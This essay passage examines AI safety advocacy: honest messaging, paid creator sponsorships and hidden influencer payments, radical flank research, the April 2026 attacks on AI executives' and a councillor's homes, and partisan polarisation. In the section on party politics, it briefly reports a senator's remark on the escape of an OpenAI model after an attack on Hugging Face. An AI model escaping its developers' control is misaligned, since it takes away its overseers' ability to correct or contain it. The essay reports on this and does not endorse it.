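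Ng disagrees deeply with people who fear extinction but respects their honesty if they are sincere. Alfour would agree with him about respecting sincerity, though about very little else. But this respect didn't make Ng easier to persuade, since he is glad that his side "beat back" their argument.

He usefully suggests checking whether a group's position stays consistent or changes with whatever might sway the public that month. A group would fail this test if it campaigned about water in the spring and war in the autumn without wanting any particular rule on either. It would pass if it always asked for the same audit law but talked about chatbots when explaining it to parents and weapons when explaining it to veterans, provided the audits really covered both.

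Researchers can also test messages to find out whether people understand them. One organisation that explains AI to policymakers holds many sessions with volunteers, notes what confuses them and rewrites the explanation, while still stating its own uncertainties. Ng's complaint doesn't apply to this kind of testing, but it applies better to Seismic's survey, which asked people which messages would make them most likely to act.

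Ng's main example of the harm is nuclear power. He says oil companies spent years making people afraid of it, and that the resulting shortage of nuclear plants led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. He blames propaganda for too much, since accidents and construction costs also held nuclear power back. But his example does show the problem with concealment, because people can't allow for a competitor's interest in a warning if they don't know the competitor is paying for it.

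Jasmine Sun takes a more permissive view on jasmi.news. Sun admires how much people in AI safety value honesty, but not their "total disregard for audience", and writes that "there are multiple ways to say a true thing." By this argument, a campaigner could choose what to emphasize for each audience without hiding anything.

But some specialists will find it hard to sound sincere about everyday concerns. When Sun told people in AI safety in early 2025 about an interest in how AI affects work, one dismissive reply was "I don't worry much about short-term harms." Sun notes that some AI safety organisations have since changed their attitude, but an opponent could still quote such remarks whenever a safety group begins its argument with jobs.

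The simplest remedy is for campaigners to tell people their main concern. A campaigner could say to parents, "I'm most worried that we'll lose control of AI. I'm here because this law would protect your children too." Some parents might withdraw their support, but those who stayed would be much less likely to feel deceived later. Researchers could find out how many would leave by adding those two sentences to half of the messages in a trial.

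### Paying people with an audience

Safety groups have started paying creators for videos because few people watch the groups' own. The Inquirer reports that everything on ControlAI's YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views, while one paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's popular science channel, and 1.8 million people watched the episode.

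The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Pro-Human Assembly, has funded 30 projects through a programme for online creators and plans to spend $100,000 a month. Its *Digital Media Accelerator* asks for people who already have a following and can explain problems such as losing control of AI or "Big Tech power concentration". The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, required creators to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society while they took part.

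A sponsor that pays a popular creator benefits from the audience's trust in that creator. Green told the Inquirer that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so viewers who assumed he shared ControlAI's fears would have been wrong. He said he wanted to expose his audience to a range of views.

The sponsors have been fairly open. The institute advertises its programme, and ControlAI discussed its sponsorships with a newspaper. It is less clear how consistently the creators labelled individual posts. In most US states, an influencer can take money to endorse a candidate without telling followers, and federal rules don't forbid it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

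The most damaging story came from Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a large YouTube audience. She refused an offer from an agency that wanted her to warn viewers that AI would destroy humanity, and described the offer in a video on 5 September 2026. *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?", 2026), an essay on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, reports that the agency wouldn't name its client and had already written the script, chosen the papers to cite, and decided how frightened she should look.

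Nobody has publicly identified the client, so the offer isn't evidence against any particular safety group. Opponents of other causes still used it. The next day, Worrall's *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us* (2026) described the offer to readers of Watts Up With That?, a blog sceptical of climate change, as "a tangled web of murky motives".

The Chinese essay also describes the recruitment page for Protect What's Human, the institute's $8 million advertising campaign, where a public relations firm was looking for builders, teachers, parents and veterans to speak as ordinary people. This is conventional advertising if the audience knows who paid. Otherwise, it is close to the astroturfing Anton Leicht warned about.

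The industry seems to have been less open. Build American AI offered creators about $5,000 a post, according to a WIRED report reproduced by the Tech Oversight Project (2026). The institute's monthly budget would buy 20 posts at that price. WIRED's writer was among those invited to take part. In one sample message, a parent worried that China would get "personal data from me and my kids". Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) found that more than 80 people on X had probably taken money to promote articles friendly to the industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of their posts had no label disclosing payment. Model Republic belongs to a group that campaigns against AI companies, and it infers many of the payments from patterns in the posts.

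The industry's conduct doesn't excuse safety groups, which have more to lose from hidden payments. They are asking people to believe an alarming prediction that few can check, so they depend heavily on people believing they are sincere.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of the technology. The investor Marc Andreessen has called efforts to communicate AI risk "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that works on fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that the money behind both sides had polarised the field and drawn attention away from civil rights.

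These attacks also target groups that don't campaign. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares safety specialists to the "censorship industry", its name for the people who advised social media companies on disinformation. One group it criticizes is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The article objects to METR's collaboration with the RAND Corporation, which gets much of its money from the federal government, and to its chief executive's past support for open borders.

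There is little sign so far that the accusations have changed the public's mind. Polls and ballot measures in autumn 2026 still went strongly against the industry. The accusations may matter more to a Republican official deciding whose advice to take.

### Do radicals help or harm the moderates?

A movement's reputation also depends on members nobody controls. The "radical flank effect" is social scientists' term for the help or harm that a movement's radicals do to its moderates. Radicals might make everyone in the movement look dangerous, or they might make the moderates seem reasonable by comparison.

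*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) found the second effect in two experiments on animal rights and climate change, with 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical one. The moderates seemed less extreme by contrast. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced the effect, but a radical agenda alone did not.

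This result suggests that ControlAI's demand for a ban on superintelligence wouldn't make the public any fonder of people who want only audits, because ControlAI's agenda is radical but its tactics are emails and meetings. That weakens some advocates' hope that such demands will make audits look like a modest compromise. Politicians may react differently. Two members of the House of Lords who rejected a moratorium asked for testing or audits in the same debate, though they might have done so anyway.

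The largest study of disruptive climate protest comes from Britain, where groups such as Just Stop Oil blocked roads. Vandeweerdt and a co-author report preliminary results in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*. They gathered every mainstream news article about disruptive environmental protest over two years and drew a random sample of 100, weighted towards those with more readers. They then showed one article each to 2,573 adults and compared their attitudes with those of 649 adults who read none.

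| Measure | Without an article | Change after reading one |
|---|---|---|
| Named the environment among Britain's top problems | 13% | Up 13 points |
| Supported three environmental policies, on average | 47% | Up 3 points |
| Considered themselves environmentalists | 54% | Down 5 points |
| Concern about climate change | Not given | No measurable effect |
| Intention to act | Not given | No measurable effect |

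The protests made people think about the environment but also made them less keen to call themselves environmentalists. Vandeweerdt and a co-author lean towards calling the activism beneficial overall, because they think policy support matters more than identity. Of the twelve colleagues they asked, six agreed, one disagreed and five thought it too uncertain to say.

The gain in policy support is the weakest of the three changes. A simple comparison of groups this size has a margin of error of about four points, so a three-point gain presumably depends on statistical adjustments. The researchers measured the effect of one article right after people read it, and don't know whether such effects add up or fade. Over the same two years, British attitudes to the environment moved away from what the activists wanted.

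These results apply only partly to AI. AI's opponents would welcome a rise in salience, since hardly any voters name AI as their main issue. But Britons have known for decades what environmentalists want, and someone who dislikes Just Stop Oil can still support a familiar policy such as phasing out petrol cars. Few people could name a policy that the AI safety movement supports. If the first thing they learned about the movement was that its members had blocked a road, they might not know that anyone was asking for audits. The fall in identification could also do more harm to a movement that has yet to recruit most of its members.

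The study doesn't cover violence either. *Agenda Seeding* (Omar Wasow, 2020) estimates that violent American protests in the 1960s moved white voters towards the Republicans, while nonviolent ones helped the Democrats. This is a reason not to rely too much on the contrast effect, because votes are better evidence than opinions people give a minute after reading about two groups.

### The attacks of April 2026

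Before dawn on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Transformer reports that police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. His backpack reportedly contained a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within two days, other attackers shot at the house. Police arrested two people, aged 23 and 25, who reportedly had no connection to the first suspect, then released them while the investigation continued. Neither attack injured anyone.

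Earlier that month, somebody fired 13 shots at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had recently approved a data center in his district and told a hostile public meeting that it should create 300 jobs over three years.

The man arrested on 10 April had written online about extinction risk. In one post he called AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths" who were "gambling with your future and the lives of your children". He had also reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over about two years. Much less is known about the people accused of the shooting, but the note at Gibson's house suggests a local grievance unrelated to superintelligence.

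PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence". Most prominent people in AI safety also condemned it, including some of Altman's harshest critics. Many people outside the field did not, and Instagram users posting under their full names celebrated the attack. One asked where to donate towards bail.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the attacks on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". Lehane has an interest in discrediting OpenAI's critics, but his argument deserves an answer. Someone who believes that a few named people are about to kill everyone may conclude that violence would save lives. Sun doesn't blame safety writing for the attacks, but thinks the safety community should have expected them, especially given its more inflammatory language.

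Some of that language has been reckless. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, the campaigner who wants to reach the public by "side roads", as its director of public engagement. It parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after podcast clips emerged in which he said people should respond to the AI race by going to the companies' laboratories to "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down.

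Transformer offers a different explanation, that frightened people had no effective way to act on their fears. On this view, specialists sounded the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn anxiety into political work. The article points out that climate activists have warned of catastrophe for decades without causing much violence against oil executives.

The suspect's history makes this harder to accept. He had found PauseAI, which offers the peaceful outlet that Transformer recommends, and allegedly turned to violence anyway. Supporters of the theory can reply that chatting on a forum isn't the same as belonging to a local group, with work to do and friends who might notice a change. The comparison with climate is also imperfect, because climate change has millions of contributors and unfolds over decades, whereas some safety advocates expect a handful of companies to end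 the world within years.

Neither explanation accounts for all three attacks. Campaigners who never mentioned extinction would still have to worry about cases like Gibson's, and a message about greedy billionaires also gives an angry person somebody to blame. Millions of people have heard that AI might kill everyone, and almost none have attacked anybody. Campaigners can keep warning about extinction and drop the personal abuse, because the case for audits doesn't depend on Sam Altman's character.

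### Where the parties divide

Voters in both major American parties dislike AI, but Democrats dislike it more intensely. An October 2026 CNBC poll, reported by Political Wire, and a University of Massachusetts survey from the previous August both found this pattern for data centres. In a June 2025 survey, the Pew Research Center asked about AI in daily life and found almost no gap between the parties.

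| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, 2025) | 51% | 50% |
| Oppose a data centre in their community (University of Massachusetts, 2026) | 76% | 52% |
| Would support a data centre near their home (CNBC, 2026) | 4% | 24% |

A majority of Republicans in the August survey still opposed a local data centre, so the parties differ only in degree on that question. They may be more deeply divided over whether to stop development. In the CNBC poll, supporters of Trump's MAGA movement preferred continued development to a pause by about two to one, but without the matching figure for Democrats, the size of the gap is unknown. The other questions come from different pollsters and years, so they don't prove that the parties are moving apart.

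The politics of climate change began in a similar way. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Gallup found in the late 1990s that about half of each party's supporters thought global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. The Republican nominee that year, John McCain, still wanted a limit on emissions. When the House passed a bill to set one in 2009, only eight Republicans voted for it, and the Senate never passed it.

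The usual explanation for the split between Republicans and Democrats over climate change is that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks spent years casting doubt on the science. Merkley and Stecula add another in *Party Cues in the News* (2021), a study of decades of news coverage. They found that Republican voters became more sceptical after prominent Democrats such as Al Gore featured heavily in that coverage. People who know little about a subject often judge it by who is speaking, and many Republicans heard about climate change mainly from politicians they disliked.

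If AI follows the same course, Democrats could harm the cause by making it their own. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, Senator Chris Murphy wrote that the escape of an OpenAI model "should scare the hell out of everyone" and that Trump was protecting the industry from regulation. This was fair political criticism, but it encouraged Trump's supporters to treat a warning about AI as an attack on their president. Still, Democrats have good reason to campaign on an issue where most voters agree with them, and safety advocates will need Democratic votes in the new Congress.

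Opponents are already trying to make technical rules look partisan. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* describes groups based in Washington and San Francisco that promoted AI safety bills in conservative states. The groups commissioned polls that showed strong support, and used polling in a mass texting campaign that urged voters to press their representatives. In Tennessee the campaign ran under the name Tennesseans for AI Safety. Opponents can easily attack a national campaign for using a local name, even if its poll is accurate, and the campaign would have lost little by labelling itself honestly.

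Republican leaders have not settled on a position, however, which is the main difference from climate change after 2009. Innovation Council Action, a group Sacks endorsed, planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans in the midterms. Yet Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, argued that states must keep their power to pass AI laws, according to Transformer. WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI* describes a conservative gathering in 2025 at which some speakers treated AI's makers as a threat to faith and children.

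The Trump administration has changed course too. In June 2025 it renamed the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that less than a year later the renamed institute was preparing to review AI models for danger. Republican voters who take their cue from the president have therefore heard both that safety is a pretext for regulation and that the government needs to check AI models for danger.

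Democrats aren't united behind extinction warnings either. Replying to Nate Soares in the left-wing outlet Zeteo, Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI impress investors and that AI companies' damage to the environment is the greater threat.

The choice of borrowed message could affect which positions the parties take on AI. Environmental harm did best in Social Change Lab's British trial, but an American campaign that opened with carbon emissions would link AI safety to thirty years of party conflict over climate. Messages about children have less partisan history, and in Seismic's American survey the message about weapons of mass destruction did well among Trump voters. The choice of ally matters for the same reason, since a conservative who hears Steve Bannon or Marsha Blackburn ask for limits on AI is less likely to conclude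 that only Democrats want them.
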